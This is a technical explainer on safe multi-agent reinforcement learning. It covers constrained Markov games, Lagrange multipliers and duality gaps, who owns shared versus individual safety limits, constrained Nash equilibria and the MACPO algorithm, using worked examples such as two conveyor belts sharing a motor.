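# Shared and individual safety constraints in cooperative, competitive and general-sum multi-agent reinforcement learning

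## Who owns the reward and who owns the limit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that measures how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that number over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a measure of harm, such as collisions or overheating, and a limit on how much of it the program may cause. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs learn in the same environment, and each program's actions affect the others' results.

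The mathematics of safe multi-agent reinforcement learning depends on whether the agents share a goal and on whether a safety limit applies to all of them jointly or to only one. A company can train all the robots in its warehouse for a single goal, but cars from rival makers have no common goal and still must not hit each other.

### One agent under one limit

Most of the vocabulary comes from the case of a single agent, meaning one learner or decision-maker. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (where the robot is, how fast it moves), takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The score of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below one:

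$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Safety enters as another number, the cost $c(s,a)$, which adds up in the same way to an expected total $J_c(\pi)$. With $d$ for the limit, the task becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) credits the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. A policy is feasible if it meets every limit that applies.

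Some engineers subtract the harm from the reward with a fixed weight, but they then have to guess the weight, whereas they can state a limit on harm in advance. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out that there is no straightforward relation between the weight and the amount of harm in the final policy, so tuning the weight can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

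Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The short one earns a reward of 10 but crosses a corridor full of people, at a cost of 1. The long one earns 4 and has no cost. The limit is an average of 0.3 crossings per trip. Always taking the short route breaks the limit, while always taking the long one leaves the allowance unused. The best feasible policy randomly takes the short route on 30 per cent of trips and earns 5.8 on average. An agent without limits never needs to randomise, but under a limit the best policy is generally random, and this becomes important once there are several agents.

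### Putting a price on the cost

The standard way to find such a policy is the multiplier method. It charges the agent a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost, and trains it on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$. No limit remains in that problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms apply. The method then compares the resulting cost with the limit and corrects the price, with a step size $\alpha$:

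$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\}.$$

The multiplier rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the policy has become more cautious than it needs to be. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a learned price of constraint violation".

Whether a price can do the work of a limit is a mathematical question. For any price, let

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big[\,J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

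$g(\lambda)$ is never below the best feasible reward, because the term after the minus sign is zero or negative for a feasible policy, so subtracting it never lowers the reward. The minimum of $g$ is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. For the delivery robot, $g(\lambda)$ equals $10 - 0.7\lambda$ for $\lambda$ up to 6 and $4 + 0.3\lambda$ above that. Its minimum is 5.8, at $\lambda = 6$. The best feasible policy also earns 5.8, so the gap is zero.

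Paternain and colleagues proved that a single agent's problem has zero duality gap whenever the rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare (the Slater condition). Their proof describes a policy by the discounted frequency of each state-action pair. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and some policy can produce any given blend of two other policies' frequencies. The best attainable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. A straight line can touch a concave curve from above at any point, and the slope of that line is the Lagrange multiplier. If the curve had a dent, no single multiplier would pick out a point inside it. Paternain and colleagues also show that the duality gap stays small when a neural network represents the policy, provided the network can approximate any policy closely.

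The result concerns only values, so a zero duality gap does not guarantee a safe policy. With a Lagrange multiplier of 6, both of the robot's routes have a value of 4 after the penalty, so "always take the short route" is optimal for the penalized problem even though it breaks the limit. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes the general point that the set of policies that are optimal at the right multiplier differs from the set that solves the constrained problem.

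In practice this causes oscillation. When the multiplier is below 6, the robot always takes the short route and the multiplier rises; when it is above 6, the robot always takes the long route and the multiplier falls. Over many rounds the robot takes the short route about 30 per cent of the time, which is right on average, but each individual policy is either unsafe or too cautious. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar jump in the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the exactly optimal multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even when the cost estimates are perfect. The paper's method replaces this jump with a smooth response that can start before the limit is broken.

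The usual convergence guarantees cover only the average over the run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that using such a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy and drawing one at random for deployment, and the one drawn may violate the limit badly. Like several earlier groups, they add a bonus for randomness to the reward, which makes the best policy unique for each value of the multiplier. With a bonus of weight 1, the delivery robot would settle on 30 per cent short trips at a multiplier of about 6.85, slightly above 6. Lu and colleagues prove that, for one agent, the final policy of their algorithm, which is the one somebody would actually deploy, comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and of the limits after roughly $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ policy updates.

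### Limits on the average and limits at every step

All the limits so far apply to an expected total. A robot limited to an average of 0.3 corridor crossings per trip may still cross the corridor on any particular trip. For wear, energy or congestion, a limit on the expected total is usually what the designer means. But for a motor that burns out the first time its torque exceeds the maximum, or a car that has to keep a minimum distance from the one ahead, the limit has to hold at every step.

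Wachi, Shen and Sui list seven common formulations of safety constraints in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Besides a limit on the expected total cost, these include a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, a limit on the expected cost at each step, and a limit that the actual cost must respect at each step with probability one. The expected total is popular partly because it is convenient. If reward and cost have the same discount factor, the value of "reward minus multiplier times cost" equals the value of the reward minus the multiplier times the value of the cost, and the multiplier method relies on this. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state does not split up this way, but it never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so a designer can cap that number instead and accept some extra caution.

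Limits at every step need other methods. Kushwaha and colleagues describe filters that check each action before it takes effect and replace an unsafe one with a safe alternative. Another method gives each state its own multiplier, usually by training a second network to supply the values. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network makes the oscillation worse, partly because it carries high multipliers over from hazards to safe regions nearby. Unlike with average limits, respecting the limit now may not be enough to respect it a second later, since a car can be at a legal distance and already be going too fast to stop.

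### Several agents and three separate questions

With several agents the model becomes a constrained Markov game. There are $N$ agents. In state $s$ each agent $i$ draws an action $a_i$ from its own policy $\pi_i$, and the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1,\dots,a_N)$ determines the probabilities of the next state. Agent $i$ receives a reward $r_i(s,\mathbf{a})$, there are one or more costs $c_j(s,\mathbf{a})$, and each cost has a limit $d_j$. Usually the agents randomise separately, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

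$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid s).$$

The zero duality gap depends on being able to mix joint policies freely, which is not possible when the joint policy must be a product of the agents' individual policies. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gap can then be nonzero even when all agents have the same reward.

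Labels such as "cooperative" and "competitive" tend to combine three separate questions: whether the agents share one reward or each have their own, whether a limit belongs to all of them or to one, and whether the cost under that limit depends on one agent's behaviour or on everyone's. The answers are independent, and it is easy to think of an example of every combination.

| Reward | Limit belongs to | Cost depends on | Example |
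|---|---|---|---|
| common | each agent | its own behaviour | robots on one job, each with a torque limit for its own motors |
| common | each agent | everyone's behaviour | robots on one job, each with its own allowance of bumps against teammates |
| common | all agents | one agent's behaviour | a survey team that answers together for the temperature of the one robot carrying the samples |
| common | all agents | everyone's behaviour | robots moving a package that must clear an obstacle |
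| separate | each agent | its own behaviour | rival delivery drones, each with a battery allowance |
| separate | each agent | everyone's behaviour | network users, each with a ceiling on its own delay, which grows with everybody's traffic |
| separate | all agents | one agent's behaviour | factories under one joint discharge permit, when only one of them has an outfall |
| separate | all agents | everyone's behaviour | rival drivers under one traffic rule against collisions |

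Most research skips the rather odd cases in which every agent is responsible for something only one agent controls. The other cases all appear in the literature. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of test tasks, the agents share a reward but each has its own costs and limits. In the transport task of *SafeDiSTL* (2026), the shared limit applies to the distance between a package and an obstacle, which depends on all the robots that move the package. *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria* (2012) studies agents with separate objectives and private limits, where one agent's constrained cost can depend on what the others do.

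Kushwaha and colleagues write that constraints in fully cooperative problems are typically shared, or at least that all agents have an interest in meeting all of them. MACPO, the best-known algorithm they cover for teams, gives each robot its own limits. This is consistent with their description, because a limit can apply to one robot while the whole team has an interest in meeting it.

The question about dependence is also less clear-cut than it looks in the table. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, an agent's cost is a function of only the state and that agent's action, but the state includes the other agents. If a teammate pushes a robot into a hazard, the robot incurs the cost. The expected cost therefore still depends on the joint policy, as the benchmark's notation reflects. Ruling out this indirect influence requires assuming that no agent can affect another's state, as *Constrained Cost-Coupled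 Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes* does. In that paper, the agents influence each other only through the costs.

The designer also partly decides who owns a limit. When a shared cost is a sum of parts that each depend on one agent, as with an energy budget, the designer can split the limit among the agents. A limit on collisions can't be split this way, because a collision depends on the positions of both agents. Kushwaha and colleagues list dividing such joint limits among the field's hard problems.

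### Best policy or equilibrium

A team with a common reward has the same aim as a single agent, which is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that meet every limit. For a team, this is a joint policy. Who owns which limit hardly affects this aim. If each robot has its own limit, *Safety-Gymnasium* defines the feasible joint policies as those that satisfy all the individual limits at once. Ownership does affect how a learning algorithm attributes violations to the robots and divides corrections among them.

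When agents have separate rewards, a joint policy that is best for one is generally not best for another, so they have no common objective to maximise unless somebody decides how to weigh their rewards against each other. The usual goal is instead a stable outcome called a constrained Nash equilibrium (or generalised Nash equilibrium). This is a set of feasible policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy while staying within the limits it must respect.

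In symbols, let $\pi_{-i}$ stand for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and let $F_i(\pi_{-i})$ be the set of policies for agent $i$ that meet all the limits it must respect, given what the others do. Feasible policies $\pi^* = (\pi_1^*,\dots,\pi_N^*)$ form a constrained Nash equilibrium if, for every agent $i$,

$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \le J_i(\pi^*) \quad \text{for all } \pi_i \in F_i(\pi_{-i}^*).$$

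Learning algorithms usually aim for an approximate version, in which no agent could gain more than some small $\varepsilon$.

The set $F_i$ depends on who owns each limit. If a limit is shared, agent $i$ may not make any change that breaks it. If the limit belongs to agent $j$ alone, agent $i$ may ignore it, and agent $j$ must adjust its own behavior to meet it.

Two farms pump water from the same well. Each farm's pump controller chooses an amount, $x_1$ or $x_2$, between 0 and 1, and the well can safely supply a total of 1, so the limit is $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. A unit of water is worth 3 on the first farm and 1 on the second. If the controllers work as a team to maximize total value, they send all the water to the first farm and earn 3. If each controller works for its own farm and the limit is shared, every division that uses all the water is an equilibrium, however unequal, because neither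 farm can take more without breaking the limit. If the limit applies only to the first farm, perhaps because only its permit mentions the well, the second controller pumps 1 unit whatever the first does, so the first must pump nothing. This is the only equilibrium, and its total value is 1. The well can supply the same amount in all three cases, but the division of water can change with who owns the reward and who owns the limit.

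If the second pump could draw 2 units, the first controller could not stay within its limit and no equilibrium would exist. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) traces this problem back to early work on equilibrium existence. Gérard Debreu's 1952 result let each agent have its own constraint, but assumed that every agent has a feasible choice whatever the others do. J. B. Rosen's 1965 result avoided that assumption for constraints that all agents share, but needed a condition on the shape of the feasible region instead.

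Who owns the constraints also affects how hard a game is to solve. Jordan and Kamgarpour cite proofs that even well-behaved zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss, become intractable when each agent has its own constraint that depends on both agents' choices. These games are tractable when the constraints are shared and the feasible region is convex. *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a zero-sum game whose constraints depend on both agents, where the goal is a constrained Nash equilibrium.

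Work on teams also uses equilibria, because they are easier to reach than the best joint policy. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) considers agents with a common objective and a shared limit at every step, and proves convergence to an equilibrium. For a team, this is a weaker result than convergence to the best joint policy, because two agents may be able to improve a policy together even when no single agent can improve it alone.

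Most published research is about teams, as Kushwaha and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their survey ("Most existing work in SafeMARL addresses cooperative settings"). They explain that even without safety limits, multi-agent learning is most manageable when the agents form a team or when exactly two agents directly oppose each other. They consider algorithms for constrained equilibria "not well-developed", but Alatur and colleagues, and Jordan and Kamgarpour, both give methods that provably reach a constrained Nash equilibrium under shared limits without requiring a common reward. Both methods do require that a single function track every agent's gain from changing its own policy, which is true of some congestion problems but not of conflicts of interest in general.

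## A two-agent team with one cost limit

The game with which Alatur and colleagues proved that a team can have a nonzero duality gap is small enough to solve by hand.

Two agents share one reward, and each acts once, in a single state. The paper gives only the numbers, which can be illustrated with two conveyor belts in a row. Each belt's controller chooses slow (action 1) or fast (action 2). The team's reward is 3 if both belts run slowly, 4 if both run fast and 2 if the speeds differ. Running both belts fast overheats a shared motor and has a cost of 1, while every other combination has a cost of 0. The team's expected cost may be at most 1/2.

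Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second belts run fast. Because the agents randomise separately, both run fast with probability $pq$, which is also the expected cost. The expected reward is

$$3(1-p)(1-q) + 2(1-p)q + 2p(1-q) + 4pq \;=\; 3 - (p+q) + 3pq,$$

and the team has to make this as large as possible while keeping $pq \le 1/2$.

For any fixed value $k$ of the product $pq$, the reward is highest when $p+q$ is smallest, which happens at $p=q=\sqrt{k}$. The reward is then $3 - 2\sqrt{k} + 3k$. It is 3 at $k=0$, falls to 2.67 at $k=1/9$ and rises to 3.09 at the cost limit, $k=1/2$. So the best independent policies reach the cost limit by running each belt fast with probability 0.707, and they earn only 0.09 more than policies that always run both belts slowly.

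If both controllers can see the same coin flip, they can both run fast on heads and both run slowly on tails. The expected cost is then 1/2 and the expected reward is 3.5. No joint policy within the limit earns more, because the team can collect the reward of 4 at most half the time and the next best reward is 3.

| How the belts choose | Both slow | Speeds differ | Both fast (= cost) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
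| always slow | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| always fast | 0 | 0 | 1 (breaks the limit) | 4 |
| separately, fast with probability 0.707 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 3.09 |
| shared coin | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.5 |

The last two rows have the same cost. The coin's whole advantage is that the speeds never differ.

### Pricing the cost

With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the cost, the agents maximise

$$3 - (p+q) + 3pq - \lambda\,(pq - \tfrac12)$$

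with no limit. For a fixed $q$ this is a straight line in $p$, and the other way round, so some choice of certain speeds is always optimal. Two slow belts score $3 + \lambda/2$ and two fast belts score $4 - \lambda/2$, while belts with different speeds always score less than two slow ones. The larger of the first two numbers is smallest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 3.5. The duality gap is therefore 3.5 minus 3.09, or 0.41.

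At $\lambda = 1$, "always slow" and "always fast" tie with a score of 3.5, even though "always fast" has twice the allowed cost. For the delivery robot with two routes, the best feasible policy was one of the tied policies. Here, the best feasible policies are those with probability 0.707, which score only 3.09 at this multiplier and are not optimal at any other.

A multiplier method with exact updates will therefore alternate between running both belts fast, when the multiplier is below 1, and running both slowly, when it is above 1. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the average excess over the limit during training tends to zero or below, provided the multiplier grows more slowly than the number of updates. This guarantee does not rule out the alternation, because the alternating policies satisfy it even though none of them is the policy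 the team needs.

The usual remedy for a single agent is to store the policies and draw one at random. This works for the belts only if both controllers draw the same one, which amounts to a shared coin flip. If each draws separately, each belt runs fast half the time and the team earns 2.75, less than if both belts always ran slowly.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that a policy can maximise the penalised objective and still break the constraints. Its method makes the multiplier an input to every agent's policy. If the multiplier kept oscillating during operation and both belt controllers read the same value, the oscillation would replace the coin by making them switch speed together.

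Alatur and colleagues also tested the priced problem on a 4 by 4 grid. Two agents start in the bottom-left cell and have six steps to reach a target worth 10, and the team earns the sum of what they collect. The agents collide whenever they share a cell other than the start or the target. Each collision costs 1, and the limit on expected cost was 0.1. In one solution of the priced problem, the agents collided once in every run, so the expected cost was ten times the limit. The paper's algorithm, in which agents take turns to improve within the feasible set, ended with a collision probability of 0.1.

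In the grid example, the unsafe policy is only one of several solutions to the priced problem, and a designer who measured its cost would reject it. But in the belt example, rejecting "always fast" leaves only "always slow", which is safe but not the best the agents can do separately.

### The dent in the curve

The proof of zero duality gap for one agent relies on blending policies freely. A joint policy for the belts consists of four probabilities, one for each combination of speeds. If the belts randomise separately, these must satisfy

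$$P(\text{slow, slow})\cdot P(\text{fast, fast}) \;=\; P(\text{slow, fast})\cdot P(\text{fast, slow}).$$

"Always slow" and "always fast" both satisfy this equation, with both sides equal to zero. An equal blend of the two is the shared coin, which gives 1/4 on the left and zero on the right. The set of independent policies is therefore non-convex, because it contains the two endpoints but none of the points between them.

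With a shared coin, the best reward rises linearly with the cost limit $d$, as $3 + d$. With separate randomisation, it stays at 3 until $d$ reaches 4/9, then follows $3 - 2\sqrt{d} + 3d$ up to 4 at $d = 1$. This curve lies below the shared-coin line between $d = 0$ and $d = 1$, and the duality gap at $d = 1/2$ is the vertical distance between them.

### Equilibria that are not the best policy

A team that cannot find its best policy might settle for a constrained Nash equilibrium. The belts have infinitely many, because every point on the curve $pq = 1/2$ is one. If the second belt runs fast with probability $q$, raising $p$ changes the reward at a rate of $3q - 1$. Both probabilities are at least 1/2 on the curve, so each agent would gain by running fast more often, but that would exceed the shared limit.

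The reward along the curve is $4.5 - (p+q)$. It is 3.09 in the middle and falls to 3.00 at either end, where one belt always runs fast and the other runs fast half the time. To move from an end to the middle, one belt has to slow down while the other speeds up. Slowing the first belt alone lowers the reward, and speeding up the second alone breaks the limit.

"Always slow" is also an equilibrium, because speeding up one belt only creates a mismatch. In the worst equilibrium, each belt runs fast with probability 1/3. Neither agent can then change the expected reward by itself, and the team earns 2.67. The agents' interests never conflict in this game, yet reaching an equilibrium guarantees the team neither the best reward nor the 3 it could earn at no cost by always running slow. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may miss the best equilibrium.

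### The general result for teams

*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) extends the analysis to teams with many agents, states and limits. It applies the discounted frequencies from the single-agent proof to joint actions. Because the agents randomise separately, the problem gains a quadratic equation for every state and joint action. For the belts, these reduce to the equation above. Without the quadratic equations, the problem is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. With them but without the safety limits, it is still tractable, because some deterministic policy is optimal. Chen and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem with both.

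Their argument also shows that the duality gap is the reward a team loses when its agents lack a common random signal. For any fixed multiplier, the cost becomes a penalty in the reward and no limit remains, so some deterministic joint policy is optimal. Agents can follow a deterministic policy without a shared signal, so the penalised problem has the same optimal value with or without one. A team with a shared signal is in effect a single agent choosing joint actions, and for a single agent the gap is zero. The minimum over multipliers is therefore always the reward of the best *correlated* policy that meets the cost limit, where a correlated policy is one in which agents condition their actions on the shared signal.

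Agents that randomise separately can lose a lot of reward even when the safety requirements look mild. In the paper's example, two agents earn 1 at each step on which they pick the same number, 0 or 1. The safety rules require them to agree on 0 for at least a sixteenth of the discounted time, and on 1 for at least another sixteenth. With a shared coin they can always agree, for a total reward of 2 at a discount factor of 1/2. With separate randomisation, their best option is for both to pick one number with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. They then agree on 62.5 per cent of steps on average and earn 1.25, which is 0.75 less than with the shared coin.

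Chen and colleagues also reanalysed the multiplier method for teams. The method's shortfall in reward shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, but their bound on the violations includes a term, equal to twice the duality gap, that more training does not remove. The bound does not prove that violations happen, but they do happen in the number-matching example, where the method alternates between "always 0" and "always 1", each of which breaks one of the two rules.

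Their alternative is a primal algorithm, meaning one that works on the policies directly, without multipliers:

1. Estimate the safety scores one after another, in random order.
2. If a score is below its requirement by more than a set tolerance, update all the agents' policies to raise that score.
3. If no score is that far below, update the policies to raise the reward.

In each update, every agent shifts probability towards the actions that do well against the others' current policies. The agents all update at once, so the result is good only if their separate improvements add up. Chen and colleagues define an "advantage gap" as the largest difference between the benefit of a joint action and the sum of the benefits of its parts. This difference can be large on the belts. Starting from "always slow", either agent loses 1 by switching to fast alone. These losses sum to 2, but the team gains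 1 if both agents switch together.

The primal algorithm's error bounds contain the advantage gap, whereas the multiplier method's contain the duality gap. Chen and colleagues show that neither method is always better. In the number-matching example, the primal algorithm gets close to the best independent policy from suitable starting points. In a second example, the team earns a reward only when both agents pick 0, and the safety rule requires them to pick the same number at least 90 per cent of the discounted time. Always picking 0 earns the reward and satisfies the rule, and the multiplier method finds this policy in one iteration. The primal algorithm fails if the agents' initial probabilities of picking 0 add up to one. For example, when one agent mostly picks 0 and the other mostly picks 1, each moves towards the other's number, and they approach a state in which both choose at random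 and agree only half the time.

That starting condition is plausible, since it includes the common default of giving every action the same probability. However, the proof assumes exact estimates, and noise in the estimates would probably break the symmetry in practice.

*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) keeps the multipliers even though the duality gap can be nonzero, because the Lagrangian problem suits agents that have no central controller. Each agent keeps its own estimate of the multipliers, and the estimates converge to common values. The paper proves convergence to an equilibrium point and analyses how far this point may be from the best policy. Accepting the gap in exchange for decentralised learning seems reasonable for a soft limit such as average energy use, but much less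 so for collisions.

### Papers that prove the opposite

Several papers prove strong duality, meaning a zero duality gap, for cooperative problems with limits. The belt example appears to contradict them, mostly because the papers define the team's policies differently.

In *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, Khan and Subramanian (2023) study teams in which each agent sees only part of the situation, using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In this version agents randomise independently, with "no common randomness", and they claim in a theorem that the duality gap is zero. They make the same claim in a longer companion paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), and build a learning method on it.

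The belt example fits these definitions if the agents repeat the game, and the claim then fails for any discount factor below 1/2, because the first step carries more than half of the total weight. The agents have no common signal yet, so they can avoid a mismatch on that step only by choosing their speeds deterministically. If both run fast, that step alone puts them over the cost limit. If both run slowly, less than half of the weight is left for running fast, so they cannot reach an average reward of 3.5. The dual problem still has a value of 3.5, so there is a duality gap.

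The proof relies on a minimax theorem, which needs a convex set of policies and an objective that behaves well when policies are averaged. With independent policies, each way of averaging meets only one of these requirements. Blending whole joint policies averages the rewards correctly but can produce a policy outside the set, as in the coin example. Averaging each agent's policy separately stays inside the set, but "always slow" and "always fast" then average to two belts that each run fast half the time, with a reward of 2.75 instead of 3.5.

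The version published at a control conference in December 2023, Khan and Subramanian's *A Strong Duality Result for Cooperative Decentralized Constrained POMDPs*, uses a different definition. Before the first step, the team draws a complete set of policies, one for each agent, from a joint distribution. The agents then act separately, but because they share the draw, the set of available mixtures is convex and the theorem holds. Control theorists had already used common randomness. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) describes adding private or common randomness to make sets of team strategies compact or convex. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, Khan and Subramanian (2025) state explicitly that joint randomisation "is in general necessary" for strong duality.

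The 2025 paper also shows that the agents can coordinate their random choices by sharing one random number before they start, with no messages for this purpose afterwards. Using this number to draw a deterministic policy for each agent from a joint distribution achieves the same expected rewards and costs as jointly drawing randomised policies. When the number of possible observations is finite, it also achieves the same expected rewards and costs as a coordinator who sees everything the agents see in common and randomises during the task.

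How the controllers use that number affects safety, though. If they use it to choose once between "always slow" and "always fast", the expected cost is exactly at the limit, but half of all such factories will overheat their motors on every step. If they use it to seed identical random number generators and choose again at each step, the expected cost is the same and every factory stays near the limit over a long run.

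Feng, Dorothy and Fu consider potential games with a shared constraint, a class that includes teams with a common reward, and establish a Slater condition to ensure strong duality. With independent policies, a Slater condition alone is not enough. Either belt can guarantee zero cost by running slowly, whatever the other does, so even the strong form of the condition holds, but the duality gap is still 0.41. Ensuring strong duality through a Slater condition therefore also requires either correlated policies or further restrictions on the game.

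Agents can sometimes use a clock instead of the coin. When the belts play repeatedly with a discount factor of exactly 1/2, the first step carries half of the total weight. If both run fast on that step and slowly afterwards, they earn an average of 3.5 with the cost exactly at the limit and no randomness. In the number-matching example of Chen and colleagues, policies depend only on the current state. The gap there also disappears if policies can depend on the time step, because the agents can both pick 0 on the fourth step and 1 on every other step. A team with synchronised clocks and a limit on the discounted total can therefore often switch between a safe and a profitable joint action. The belts in the original game cannot do this, because they choose only once.

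## Jointed robots trained as a team with a limit for each part

Unlike the two belts, which shared one limit, each agent in the best-known work on safe robot teams has its own limit, although all agents still earn the same reward. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) sets out this version of the problem, with two algorithms and a collection of simulated robots to test them on. A journal version, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, followed in 2023.

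In most of these simulations, the agents jointly control a single robot. The "4x2 Ant" is a four-legged robot with eight joints, and each of four agents controls two of them. In the "6x1 HalfCheetah", a flat two-legged runner, each of six agents controls one joint. Gu and colleagues have modular robots in mind, which people can assemble quickly for different jobs.

With one cost per agent, the task is to maximise the common reward $J(\pi)$ subject to

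$$J_{c,i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_i(s_t, a_{i,t})\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

As in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the cost $c_i$ depends on the state and on agent $i$'s own action, so teammates affect it only by changing later states. Gu and colleagues compare this to a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no danger of hitting a pedestrian at that moment, but the resulting traffic may soon put them in danger of doing so.

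### Costs and limits in the benchmarks

Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo adds walls and moving bombs to existing simulated robot tasks. It keeps the original rewards, which mainly favour moving forward. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite does something similar for robot arms that lift objects, stack them or fit a peg into a hole. In one version of the peg task, fourteen agents control two arms, one agent per joint. Kushwaha and colleagues list a third suite from the same group, built on the Isaac Gym simulator.

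| Task | An agent has a cost of 1 at a step if | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | the torso is within 1.8 m of a wall, or the robot has toppled over | 0.2 |
| ManyAgent Ant (several ants joined together) | the same | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | the torso is within 9 m of a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two-arm peg in hole | the peg enters an unsafe zone around the hole | 30 |

A run lasts 1,000 steps in the first three tasks and 2,000 in the last. If the ant's limit of 0.2 applies to the plain sum over a run, it allows one unsafe step in every five runs.

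The costs in the table depend on the torso or the peg, and their formulas contain no term for a particular agent. If the ant comes too close to a wall, all four agents have a cost of 1, whichever leg pushed it there. The theory gives each agent its own cost and limit, but the agents in these tasks have identical costs and limits, which amount to one limit on the whole robot.

### Updating one agent at a time

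The first of the two algorithms, MACPO, combines two older methods, Constrained Policy Optimisation and HATRPO, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Constrained Policy Optimisation tries to keep a single agent within its limits throughout training, and HATRPO improves a team by updating its agents one after another.

The sequential updates depend on an identity about advantages. The advantage $A(s,\mathbf{a})$ of a joint action is the extra reward the team can expect if it takes that action now, compared with following its current policy. For any order of the agents,

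$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{h=1}^{N} A_h(s, a_1,\dots,a_{h-1}, a_h).$$

The term $A_h$ is the gain from agent $h$'s action when the agents before it have already chosen theirs and the agents after it still follow their old policies. The sum is exact because each gain is measured from the value reached after the previous agent's action.

In the conveyor belt example, the losses from speeding up each belt alone did not add up to the team's gain of 1 from speeding up both. Counting the changes in sequence gives the correct total, because speeding up the first belt loses 1 and then speeding up the second gains 2. But the first belt's controller still incurs a loss of 1 for speeding up, so it stays slow. Sequential updates stop the agents from undoing each other's improvements, but do not help them find improvements that need two changes at once.

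One round of MACPO goes as follows.

1. The team runs its current policies. The algorithm estimates the advantages of joint actions for the reward, and for each agent the advantages of its own actions for its own cost.
2. It draws a random order of the agents.
3. The first agent looks for the new policy with the highest estimated reward, among those that stay close to its old policy and keep its own estimated cost within its limit.
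4. Each later agent does the same, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it.

The restriction to nearby policies is called a trust region. It is used because all the estimates come from states that the old policies visited, and a very different policy would visit other states. MACPO measures how far a new policy is from the old one with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as those probabilities differ more.

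### How far one agent can raise another's cost

In step 3 an agent checks only its own cost. To protect its teammates, Gu and colleagues rely on a bound. If the team moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, then

$$J_{c,i}(\pi') \le J_{c,i}(\pi) + L_i(\pi_i') + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{N} D(\pi_h, \pi_h'), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_{c,i}|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$L_i$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s own change on its cost, $A_{c,i}$ is the cost advantage of its actions, and $D$ is the largest KL divergence in any state. The last term allows for how all the agents' changes could alter the states the robot visits.

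Before agent $h$ updates, the algorithm calculates how much room each teammate has left under its limit, divides that by the teammate's $\nu_i$, and uses the smallest result as the radius of agent $h$'s trust region. Agents that update earlier use up some of the room, and an agent that lowers its own cost creates more room for later agents.

From this, Gu and colleagues conclude that the common reward never falls from one round to the next and that the policies meet every limit in every round. Training can still stall under this guarantee, because unchanged policies satisfy both conditions. If two agents are exactly at their limits, every radius is zero and no agent can change its policy, even if a better feasible policy exists.

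The theorem also requires a safe starting policy, because otherwise the first radius can be negative. The pseudocode still permits an unsafe start, and the experiments used one. The theorem also assumes exact advantages for every state and action, and exact maximisation in each update.

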